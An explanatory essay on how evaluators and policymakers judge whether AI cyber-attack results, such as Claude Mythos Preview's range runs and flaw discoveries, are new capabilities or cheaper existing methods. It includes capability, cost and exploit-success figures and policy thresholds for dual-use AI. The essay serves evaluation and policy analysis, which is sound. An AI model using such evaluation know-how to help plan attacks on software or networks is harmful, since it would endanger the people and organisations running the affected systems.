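# Telling new AI capability from existing methods at larger scale in dangerous-capability evaluations

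## What these evaluations measure and what counts as new

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these tests in computer security, biology and other fields. The usual result is a success rate, which may be the same for a system that only does what any competent security consultant does and one that does what no consultant can. Yet decisions about releasing or restricting a system often depend on how much it adds to what people could already do with existing tools.

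The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a result of this kind in April 2026. AISI had built The Last Ones, a cyber range, or simulated computer network for practising attacks. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI gave the task to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. No earlier model had completed all 32, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

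In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later checkpoint of the same model (a version saved further on in its development) did better, finishing The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had failed to finish.

### What the score leaves open

The April result showed that this model, working alone, could chain a long series of attack steps on a small and weakly defended network. AISI limited its conclusion to about that. The simulated attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, no security staff respond to the attack, and the test does not penalize the model for actions that would set off alarms.

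The people who designed the range could complete it, since they put the route there. AISI's 20-hour figure is an estimate, made on the assumption that a human expert would also complete it. The comparisons AISI published with the result are between AI models and include no human testers or conventional attack software. In a separate suite of shorter tasks, AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Those timings are used to grade a task's difficulty and do not show what a team with the same money as the model would have achieved.

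The models used ordinary tools in the original experiments on The Last Ones, which *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes. They worked from Kali Linux, a free operating system that comes with the standard tools of a professional penetration tester (someone whom companies hire to attack their own networks), and AISI added some other security tools. The model contributed the judgement about which tool to use next and the persistence to carry on for 32 steps.

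Cost is harder to estimate. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) prices Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, so an attempt that used the whole allowance would cost between $2,500 and $12,500 before any discount. With three successes in ten attempts, each completed attack would cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000. A specialist working for twenty hours at a notional $200 an hour would cost $4,000. These estimates are crude, because a successful run may stop early and the specialist might fail too, but they give no reason to think the model was the cheaper attacker in April.

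By December that had probably changed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models solved a harder range, with stronger security controls and no planted route, in every run they completed. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had switched off the models' safeguards for the test, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Because the range had no planted route, the models were not following a path the designers had laid out in advance. The test did not measure whether a human team with the same tools would have found a path, or at what price.

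### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to attack software, and that this skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

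Anthropic started Project Glasswing instead of releasing the model, giving selected defenders access so that they could find and fix flaws first. It named eleven partners at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it widened the programme (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). In October it opened a scheme with three tiers of access to applications from security professionals, and said that existing Glasswing members would move into one of the tiers.

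Secrecy makes the claims hard to check. When Carlini and colleagues wrote, over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports. Once a report is released, anyone can use its fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had the report when it published the fingerprint. Until then, the fingerprint doesn't help anyone judge how hard the flaw was to find.

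### The basic terms

Vulnerability discovery means finding a security flaw in software, and exploit development means turning a known flaw into a working attack. A model can improve more at one than the other, so Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reaches separate conclusions about Mythos Preview on each. It finds a clear advance in exploit development and an uncertain one in discovery, where spending had jumped at the same time.

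A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers when someone finds it. Evaluators like to test on zero-days because a model may remember older flaws from its training data. Carlini and colleagues give this as a main reason for testing Mythos Preview on real software instead of collections of old flaws. Using zero-days guards against recall, but it doesn't show whether an older tool, or a person with a week to spend, would also have found the flaw.

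The older tools that matter most here are fuzzing and static analysis. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. It needs a harness, a small test program that connects the fuzzer to one part of the software, and it can only expose flaws in code that its inputs reach. Static analysis means searching source code for flaws by rule, without running it. It can cover code that no test input reaches, but it produces false positives, which are reported flaws that aren't real. AI models can combine the two approaches. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview read the code for likely flaws and then ran the program to check them, as a human auditor does.

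Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that comes from access to an AI system. Measuring it requires an experiment with a control arm, a group that does the same task without the system. Suppose that 12 of 20 people succeed with the AI system and 9 of 20 succeed without it. The success rates are 60% and 45%, so the uplift is 15 percentage points. If the organisers had also barred the control arm from using a search engine, and only 2 of its 20 members had succeeded, the uplift would have been 50 percentage points with the same AI system. The AISI test had no control arm because it measured what a model could do alone.

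### Four claims that "new" can make

People who call an AI result new, or novel, may be making any of four claims:

1. New finding: nobody had previously found this flaw or result.
2. New method: nobody had previously used this way of getting it.
3. Out of reach: no existing combination of people and tools could have got it.
4. Wider access: people with less skill, or with far less money, can now get it.

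A new finding is the easiest kind of novelty to check, but whether it counts as new can change over time. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical count by a security vendor, uses figures from Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. At the start of November the ledger held 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked about 1,650 as duplicates. VulnCheck attributes the duplicates to slow repair, since the longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more likely someone else is to find it too. Some of the duplicates may therefore have been new when the model found them. The ledger also omits the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*.

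There is less evidence for claims of a new method. According to Epoch AI, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, thought Mythos Preview was as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw. Constantin reports that on the harder range, whose results AISI published in December, the OpenAI models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, and that AISI had not seen models do this on its ranges before. Human penetration testers, however, have long written their own tools.

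Showing that a result was out of reach requires evidence that people could not have achieved it, and almost nobody measures that directly. In a separate project, AISI had a model look for weaknesses in a computing system. For under £150 in tokens, it found a chain of five steps that would let an ordinary user access other users' data. AISI's engineers could follow the chain once they saw it, but they found it unintuitive and thought routine review was unlikely to find it. This is good evidence that the model outperformed routine review, but a specialist team given a month to break in would be a much tougher comparison.

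Wider access does not depend on any of the other three. An attack can be thirty years old and familiar to every expert, and still become more dangerous when thousands of beginners can carry it out. RAND, an American research organisation, makes this kind of claim in the title of *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find a serious flaw in the evening and had a working exploit by morning. This anecdote shows that such a result is possible, but the engineers were professionals at the company that built the model and there was no control group, so the size of the uplift is unknown.

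An example shows how the four differ. Suppose an experienced engineer directs an AI model to write a routine harness for an image library that nobody has fuzzed. The model runs a standard fuzzer over the weekend, which triggers a crash caused by a flaw nobody had reported. The finding is new, and the flaw is a zero-day, but the method is decades old. The engineer could have written the harness without the model and got the same crash, so the result was already within reach. If the work still needed that engineer and cost about the same, the model hasn't widened access either.

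The nearest real example is curl, a widely used and heavily audited library for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one new low-severity flaw in it and reported four false positives, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it had outdone earlier tools. Epoch AI notes that those earlier tools reportedly included several AI code scanners. The maintainer's remark is therefore a reason to doubt that Mythos Preview outdid other AI tools, but it is little evidence of what people would have found without AI.

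### Why "reachable" needs four details

The curl case depends on what the comparison includes. The counterfactual baseline is what the same people could achieve with the same time and money but without the AI system under test. A result is reachable if specified people, using specified tools, could obtain it within a specified budget and time. Without those details, "reachable" could cover nearly every flaw in every program, assuming unlimited experts and years, or hardly any, assuming one beginner and an afternoon.

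Changing the budget alone can reverse an evaluation's result, for AI models as well as for people. AISI normally caps its shorter tasks at 2.5 million tokens each so that it can compare models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt, and it did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the cap. AISI and the security company Irregular had already argued, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Humans and fuzzers need generous budgets too, because if the model gets one and the fuzzer gets only an hour, the comparison mostly measures the difference in budgets.

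The best-known flaw that Mythos Preview found had sat for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Its age shows only that people had not found it, whereas a counterfactual baseline concerns what they could have found with existing methods if they had tried as hard as the model did. Carlini and colleagues put that effort at a thousand runs, which cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they note that nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. A fair comparison would therefore give a skilled auditor $20,000, the same number of weeks and every other tool on the market.

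Deciding which other tools to allow is partly a matter of policy. Letting the auditor use last year's AI models isolates what the newest model adds, while excluding them measures what AI as a whole has added. Companies and legislators choose differently in their rules about marginal risk, which is the risk an AI system adds to what existing technology makes possible.

An auditor's success is also stronger evidence than a failure. If one auditor finds the OpenBSD flaw within those limits, the claim that it was out of reach is false. A failure supports the claim only for people of that skill with those tools, and a sceptic can always ask for a better auditor or another month. For a failed attempt to be strong evidence, evaluators have to pick skilled auditors, equip them well and publish the limits before the work starts.

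## Three views on whether AI findings must be new to matter

Most people arguing about Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 had no such test to rely on, and they disagreed about how much its result would matter. Some held that the model had found flaws that people and existing tools could not, and that governments and companies had to act at once (the out-of-reach view). Others replied that it did familiar work at a lower price, and that the most dangerous attackers could already do that work (the substitution view). A third group thought novelty was the wrong thing to argue about, because cheap, fast attacks by less skilled people are dangerous even if every step is old (the access view).

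### The out-of-reach view

Anthropic's best example comes from FFmpeg, free software that nearly every major video service relies on. Researchers have fuzzed it so heavily that there are whole papers on how to fuzz media libraries. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw there, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without catching it. Carlini and colleagues write that every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw, and that it points to a "qualitative difference" that advanced language models provide. Ordinary video files never trigger the flaw, so a fuzzer could easily miss it, but a model that reads the code can spot the mistaken assumption behind it.

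The flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily turn it into a working attack. It is much weaker evidence about danger than about how hard some flaws are to find.

Their results on exploit development are more dramatic. They gave two models a set of flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. In flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a review of Anthropic's technical report on Mythos, Davi Ottenheimer, one of the model's harshest critics, points out that almost all the successes came from the same two flaws, and that without those two the success rate fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, a barrier that limits what an attack can reach.

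Ottenheimer treats the lower figure as the real one. But an attacker needs only one flaw that works, and the older model had access to the same two flaws and almost always failed to exploit them. The lower figure does show that 72% is not the model's chance of exploiting any given flaw.

Some people outside Anthropic were alarmed by the launch results and called for immediate action. Joyce (2026), in *Mythos, Glasswing and the Vuln-pocalypse*, wrote the day after the launch that the model was more skilled than almost every human practitioner. Joyce, who used to run cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, expected adversaries to have the same abilities within about eighteen months. He told companies to list what they own, retire what they cannot defend and modernise the rest. He gave no test results of his own, so his warning rests on Anthropic's account and his long experience.

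*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, makes a fuller case for government action. It notes that in 2024 Google's Project Zero reported the first previously unknown flaw found by an AI model, and that reported totals stayed in single or double digits through most of 2025. Opus 4.6 then found more than 500 in early 2026, and Mythos Preview found thousands. IAPS wants policymakers to treat this as an urgent national security risk. It recommends public money for finding and fixing flaws in open-source software, and a federal capacity to test models, because most evaluations rely on what developers report. But the counts also rise with spending, so they don't show that the later flaws were harder to find.

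At the launch, Anthropic said that models can surpass "all but the most skilled humans", which stops short of claiming that they surpass the most skilled. Carlini and colleagues say that only expert professionals could previously produce findings of this kind, and that the particular flaws, and the ways the model combined them, were new. They concede that its exploitation techniques are well understood, but they find little reassurance in this because most human attackers also reuse known techniques.

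The out-of-reach view therefore doesn't depend on a new method and, as Anthropic describes it, doesn't claim that every finding was beyond every expert. It is stronger when applied to the total, since finding thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks would have taken an enormous amount of scarce expert time. A critic can accept all of this and still say that AI only reduced the effort needed to find such flaws.

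### The substitution view

In an article for CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, James Lewis describes Mythos as a case of the usual economic pattern of substituting machines for labour. Software in use already contains thousands of flaws, and America's main opponents employ thousands of hackers, perhaps tens of thousands, to look for them every day. A model that does the same work makes the search cheaper and lets these opponents cover more ground. But they already succeed so often, he argues, that the extra capacity may not make things much worse. In peacetime they also hold back for fear of escalation, and cheaper attacks would not remove that fear.

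Lewis sorts attackers by what they could already do. Russia, China, the US, the UK, Israel and a few others have probably had similar capabilities for years, at greater expense. Advanced criminal groups, most of them Russian-speaking, were already capable enough, but they will save money and work at a larger scale. The countries and gangs that lacked staff and money will gain the most. Lewis expects a surge in cybercrime that is costly but not an existential threat. He thinks defenders will never patch everything, so he would rather deter attackers by breaking up criminal networks and punishing hostile states.

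Lewis's claim about states is plausible, but he offers no evidence for it, and outsiders can hardly check it because intelligence agencies don't publish lists of the flaws they hold. Anthropic's claim about FFmpeg is also hard to check, since anyone looking into it can observe only that nobody reported the flaw.

Older tools have also found large numbers of unknown bugs. Finney, writing for the CHERI Alliance, which promotes hardware that guards against memory errors, recalls a programme funded by the US Department of Homeland Security. It ran Coverity, a static analysis product, on more than 150 widely used open-source projects and led to fixes for about 6,000 defects. Finding thousands of bugs therefore does not prove that a tool has a new capability. However, Coverity's 6,000 and Anthropic's thousands are not directly comparable, because many defects are not security flaws.

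Security practitioners made a related complaint, that they already knew of more flaws than they could fix. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Fortune (2026) that his industry had never had trouble finding vulnerabilities but left many of them unfixed. In *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters analysis in Insurance Journal, a researcher with early access to Mythos said AI had been finding more bugs than the researcher's team could handle "for months if not years". The researcher said the hard part was confirming and ranking the bugs, then fixing them without breaking anything. In the same article, Isaac Evans, who runs the software security company Semgrep, called the model a real technical advance but thought the public response went beyond the evidence.

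Sceptics pointed out gaps in that evidence. According to Ottenheimer, Anthropic's 244-page technical report on Mythos Preview has seven pages on cybersecurity and never mentions a fuzzer or a static analysis tool by name. He also found no false-positive rate and no figure for the share of findings already in public databases. For scale, he notes that OSS-Fuzz, a service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects, finds roughly 4,000 issues a quarter. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, also asked for false-positive rates and a comparison with existing tools. She added that the restricted release kept independent experts from checking the claims.

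Carlini and colleagues discuss fuzzers in their separate account of the tests. They ran their models on about a thousand projects from the OSS-Fuzz collection but compared the models only with one another, so the sceptics were right on this point.

False positives help determine how much labour a model replaces. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post on security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, explains that a model that reports thousands of imaginary flaws still needs skilled people to sort through them. At the launch, Anthropic said that its contractors had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. That figure measures how well the model grades its findings, but doesn't show how many of its unfiltered reports were wrong.

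Anthropic later published figures, relayed by Ottenheimer, that partly answer the question. They list 23,019 findings, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. People had checked 1,752 of those and found that 90.6% were real, which leaves about 165 false alarms. This is a good result, but the checked reports may not be typical of the rest. At the launch, another copy of the model also screened each report before any person saw it. If Anthropic kept that step, the 90.6% describes filtered output, whereas Schneier's blog had asked about raw output. The problem is smaller for memory errors, the main type in the launch results, because an automatic checker can confirm them. Carlini and colleagues had found no false positives in FFmpeg.

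A comparison with older tools would need a different experiment. Anthropic later described the launch tests as qualitative and turned to two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, for more precise measurement. These benchmarks score exploit development, so they can't show whether a fuzzer would have found the same flaws. Ottenheimer, one of the sceptics, says a competent human exploit developer would quickly have settled on the same two Firefox flaws. He may be right, but he didn't test this.

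Another common argument is that the flaws belong to familiar types. *Mythos AI is a cybersecurity threat*, an academic's article republished by Mindplex, describes many of them as variations on well-understood classes. For the same reason, the Center for Internet Security's *Mythos AI* warns leaders against confusing acceleration with transformation. This is evidence against a new method, but only weak evidence about reach, because a flaw of a familiar type can still go unnoticed for 16 years.

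### The access view

Schneier and his co-author Barath Raghavan concede the argument about novelty. In Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), they call Mythos "a real but incremental step" and allow that models from the previous month or year might have found the same flaws, though models from five years earlier could not have. Anyone who compares each release only with the last one will miss how much models have improved over those years, and Schneier and Raghavan think the important question is how to adapt.

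Sceptics of Mythos often cited tests in which the security company AISLE got small, cheap models to detect some of the software flaws Anthropic had showcased. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, replies that if other models can match Mythos, people should worry more, because the ability is already spreading. He argues that the response should depend on what the model can do and where the trend is heading, not on the model's lead over its rivals. He also put the odds that people had overstated Mythos's abilities at 50/50, and withdrew his own statement that it could break into almost any computer on Earth.

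Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, responds similarly to people who said that earlier models could already do this in December. Fox argues that if an ability counts as old after four months, that is a sign of how fast AI is progressing.

The argument from speed is that a model can matter by exploiting known flaws faster, even if it discovers nothing new. When a developer publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw, and every computer without the fix is exposed. Carlini and colleagues say that a skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to turn a fix into a working exploit. Mythos Preview did it unaided, in one case in under a day and for less than $2,000. They advise users to install updates faster and developers to ship them faster, which would still be good advice if the model had never found a new flaw.

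Analysts who play down the novelty agree. In *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an article from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Jiwon Lim argues that AI has so far made existing attack methods faster, cheaper and more accessible without changing what attacks look like. Lim still calls rapid patching an operational necessity. TrustedSec, a security consultancy, observes that the time between a flaw's disclosure and its first use in attacks had been shrinking for years, partly because of better tools and public sharing of attack code.

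IAPS reports that the average time from a flaw's disclosure to its exploitation fell from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. The last figure may exaggerate the fall. If it covers flaws disclosed in 2026, it can include only those that attackers exploited within weeks and misses any exploited later. Much of the fall also came before models had these skills. The cause hardly matters for the patching argument, because an organisation that takes three months to install a fix was already too slow. IAPS cites a survey of 150 organisations that run industrial equipment, in which only 15% applied patches at least monthly.

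Governments gave similar advice. In April, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore told organisations to prepare in its *Advisory on Risks associated with Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing reports that such models could cut the work of finding and exploiting flaws from months to hours. In May, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned of a coming "patch wave", according to The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’*. The British warning depends on people finding more flaws, since the wave consists of fixes for them, but it applies whether or not older tools could have found the same flaws.

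Patching faster won't protect everything. Schneier and Raghavan point to cars, fridges and industrial machinery that rarely or never receive updates. They would put these behind strict, constantly updated firewalls. Lim recommends layers of defence, so that exploiting one flaw doesn't give an attacker access to the whole network.

People who hold the access view disagree about who gains most. Nadya Bliss, a co-author of a National Academies report on AI and cybersecurity, says in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to need a pretty sophisticated attacker. Lewis also expects the weakest groups to benefit most. Lim picks the middle tier, because those attackers know enough to catch model mistakes that beginners often miss. In one of Lim's examples, a skilled attacker working alone broke into nine Mexican government agencies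 with help from Claude Code and ChatGPT, but personally directed every stage.

Lim's evidence comes mostly from older models, and newer ones may be shifting the benefit towards beginners. The researcher quoted by Reuters said that Mythos found more than its predecessors did, with less detailed instructions. AISI found that such models narrow the gap between amateurs and mid-level hackers, according to CyberScoop. However, AISI's tests measured what the models could do, and real amateurs might get less out of them.

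The access view also has a weakness. Almost any useful tool makes some attack cheaper, so the view's proponents need to say how much cheaper, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds no widely accepted framework for measuring that. BISI's *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* says that the model changes the economics of cyber operations, but that was hard to show in April, when a hired specialist might still have attacked AISI's range for less than the model. By December OpenAI's models had brought the price down sharply, which made the case for the access view much stronger without anyone having to settle whether any single finding was new.

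A lower price also matters only if price was holding attackers back. Ottenheimer thinks it wasn't, because they already had fuzzers, public lists of flaws and millions of unpatched machines to attack. However, Google announced on 11 May that it had caught a major cybercrime group using AI to find an unknown flaw for a planned mass attack, which suggests at least some criminals wanted more flaws than they had.

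### Commercial interests

Many people in this debate have a commercial interest in it. Anthropic sells access to the model, and most of its pledge to Project Glasswing was credit for using its own product. Khlaaf thinks the restricted release also serves Anthropic's "safety first" image. Lewis and Ottenheimer go further and see regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to its own advantage. Fox finds the marketing explanation unlikely, because a company in fierce competition gives up a lot of income by holding back a model that cost over $1 billion to train. That is a fair point, though Anthropic only partly held the model back and had set a price for its partners from the start.

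The sceptics have commercial interests too. Semgrep sells static analysis and Contrast Security sells other security products, so both would lose business if customers decided that a general-purpose model could do the job. AISLE sells a security system that uses AI models, and it argues that the system matters more than the model. Among those who argue for urgency, Joyce runs a consultancy, and TrustedSec advises companies on the patching problems it describes. Lim's figure of an 89% rise in attacks by adversaries who use AI comes from CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks and is a Glasswing partner.

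Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, would for now give almost no weight to what AI companies claim about their own models. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, suspects that the danger is smaller than Anthropic says, but passes on a friend's point that nobody can separate real concern from advertising. He concludes that governments need to oversee releases. A company's financial interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it does make some experiments less likely. One example is a head-to-head test between a model and a commercial scanner, because either seller might regret the result.

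### The questions in dispute

Four factual questions would go a long way towards settling the argument. The table gives the answers that would count against each view.

| Question about a finding | Against the out-of-reach view | Against the substitution view | Against the access view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone already know of it? | Yes | Neither answer, since old methods also turn up new flaws | Yes, if a ready-made attack was already in circulation |
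| Would existing tools have found it on the same budget? | Yes | No, unless skilled people would have found it by hand | Yes, if beginners could have run those tools |
| Would other AI models have found it? | Yes, if the claim is about one model; it may survive as a claim about AI in general | Neither answer | Neither answer, though a yes means the ability has already spread |
| Would skilled people with good tools have found it? | Yes | No | Yes, if it would have cost them about the same |

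One finding can't decide much, because all three views are about what models do in general. If fuzzers would have caught 950 of the 1,000 flaws a model found, the substitution view would correctly describe most of the model's work, but the other 50 flaws might still include the most dangerous ones. Researchers would need to ask the questions about a representative sample of findings, including routine ones that launch announcements leave out.

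Public records can settle the first question only by showing that somebody already knew of a flaw. If there is no such record, an intelligence agency may still have known.

Suppose skilled people would have found most of the flaws, at a hundred times the cost. The out-of-reach view would then be wrong about those flaws, and Lewis and Schneier would both be right about the facts. They would still disagree about what to do, because Lewis believes the leading attackers were already succeeding about as often as they could. Someone would have to study what limits attackers to find out whether Lewis is right, because testing a model cannot show that.

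## What company policies and laws require evaluators to show

Companies have to make release decisions before anyone has done that research. Many have published policies that list the dangerous abilities they test models for and the protections each would trigger. The nonprofit evaluator METR listed twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and several have revised their policies since. California and the European Union have also imposed legal duties. Companies and legislators have chosen different baselines and have set none for some of the most serious cyber abilities.

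### Where the idea of marginal risk came from

Marginal risk entered AI policy through an argument about open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) anyone can download. Critics feared that people would use these models for scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and a developer can't recall a model once others have copies. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, found that most studies of these dangers had not separated what open models added from what was already possible. A model might give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but so might a web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, describes an earlier policy brief in which the same group invited practitioners to compare open models with either closed models,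 which stay on the developer's computers, or older technologies.

Kapoor and colleagues turned this advice into six steps, which they adapted from the way security engineers analyse threats:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Give evidence of the marginal risk, given those existing risks and defences.
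5. Work out how easily people could defend against the added risk, including by using AI themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They checked seven published studies against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged the evidence in those six insufficient to show that open models had made the world more dangerous, but did not call the studies wrong. This standard puts the burden of proof on whoever says that a model adds risk, so it favours release when nobody has funded the experiment.

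They judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for automated vulnerability discovery, one of their two worked cases. Attackers already had fuzzers and free penetration-testing software. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems. The group also knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities. But in their sixth step, they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, much of the debate has been about whether that assumption still holds.

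The other case was sexual images of real people, altered without their consent. People had made these with Photoshop for years, but Kapoor and colleagues still found considerable marginal risk. Someone could adapt an open model to produce images of a particular person, then share the model with users who had no skill. Wider access alone can therefore make marginal risk high.

Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that the method doesn't weigh the benefits of a release against the added risk and can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. The analyst also chooses what to compare the model with. Older technologies are a fairly stable baseline, but closed models improve every few months, so the same open model can look less risky because a company has released something stronger.

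### What companies compare their models with

Developers have made that choice differently in three current policies: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each sets thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger protections. The table covers the thresholds for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons.

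| Threshold | Whose ability it concerns | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Novices with a basic technical background, creating known threats | Unlimited access to the tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Experts developing a new threat, or a model that completes the whole process with lab equipment | None |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | A model that automates attacks, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws | "Existing bottlenecks", with no date |
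| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | A model working without human help | None |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with, for example, an undergraduate science degree | None |
| Anthropic, novel chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team that lacks a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Attackers with low to medium resources | No generative AI |
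| Google, cyber | Anyone who would gain help with high-impact attacks | No generative AI |

OpenAI applies its best-known comparison at an earlier stage, when it decides which kinds of danger to track. A danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI counts an outcome as net new if people without advanced AI could not cause it with existing tools (for example, those "available as of 2021"). The comparison includes the scale of the harm, the kind of attacker and the cost, so an old attack can count as net new if it becomes available to beginners or costs a hundredth of what it did.

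Because OpenAI makes this comparison for a whole category, such as cybersecurity, its evaluators don't have to repeat it for each model or show that a particular zero-day was out of reach. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review, objects to requiring all five criteria at once, because the framework would then exclude dangers that are severe but hard to measure and dangers that AI makes somewhat worse but that aren't net new.

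OpenAI credits Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* as one influence on these criteria. In the 2025 version, Meta reserved its highest risk level for a model that would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of its catastrophic scenarios. This test is much harder to meet than uplift. If a well-funded laboratory could already carry out the scenario, a model that let a hundred poorer groups do it might not meet the test, depending on whether "uniquely" means that nobody could do it without the model or only that those groups couldn't.

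Anthropic sets separate thresholds for known and novel chemical and biological weapons. A model meets the first if it significantly helps people with basic training to make or obtain known weapons and use them. For novel weapons, the test is whether a model can replace scarce experts. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic (2026) revised the novel-weapons threshold in May to fit the threat it had in mind more closely.

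The main table of thresholds in Anthropic's policy has no entry for cyberattacks, although Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of its ability to carry them out. This was the most prominent cyber restriction of the year, and Anthropic imposed it without a published cyber test that the model had to fail to be released.

Google uses two baselines. To decide whether a model has reached a threshold for misuse, its evaluators ask what harm the model adds compared with a world without generative AI. To decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, they may also consider other models that the public can already use. Google gives the example of rival models that are similarly capable and have few protections, in which case releasing its own model probably adds little risk. The same model can therefore reach the misuse threshold and still have its remaining risk judged acceptable.

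These companies place the burden of proof differently than Kapoor and colleagues do. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when its staff can't rule that out, even without direct evidence that it has. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not make catastrophic misuse significantly more likely. The companies still evaluate their own models. At OpenAI, an internal group of senior staff reviews the results and advises the company's leaders, who decide. Anthropic aims to submit its risk reports to outside reviewers, but like OpenAI, it runs the tests and chooses the baseline itself.

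### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Act and the EU's code, sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The threshold in OpenAI's own policy is thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the legal definition covers much smaller disasters.

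SB 53 contains an explicit counterfactual test. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information a model outputs if the public can get substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't rely on this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. But the exclusion has no reference date, so it widens as people publish more. On a plain reading, it would even cover information from a web page that somebody wrote with a chatbot's help.

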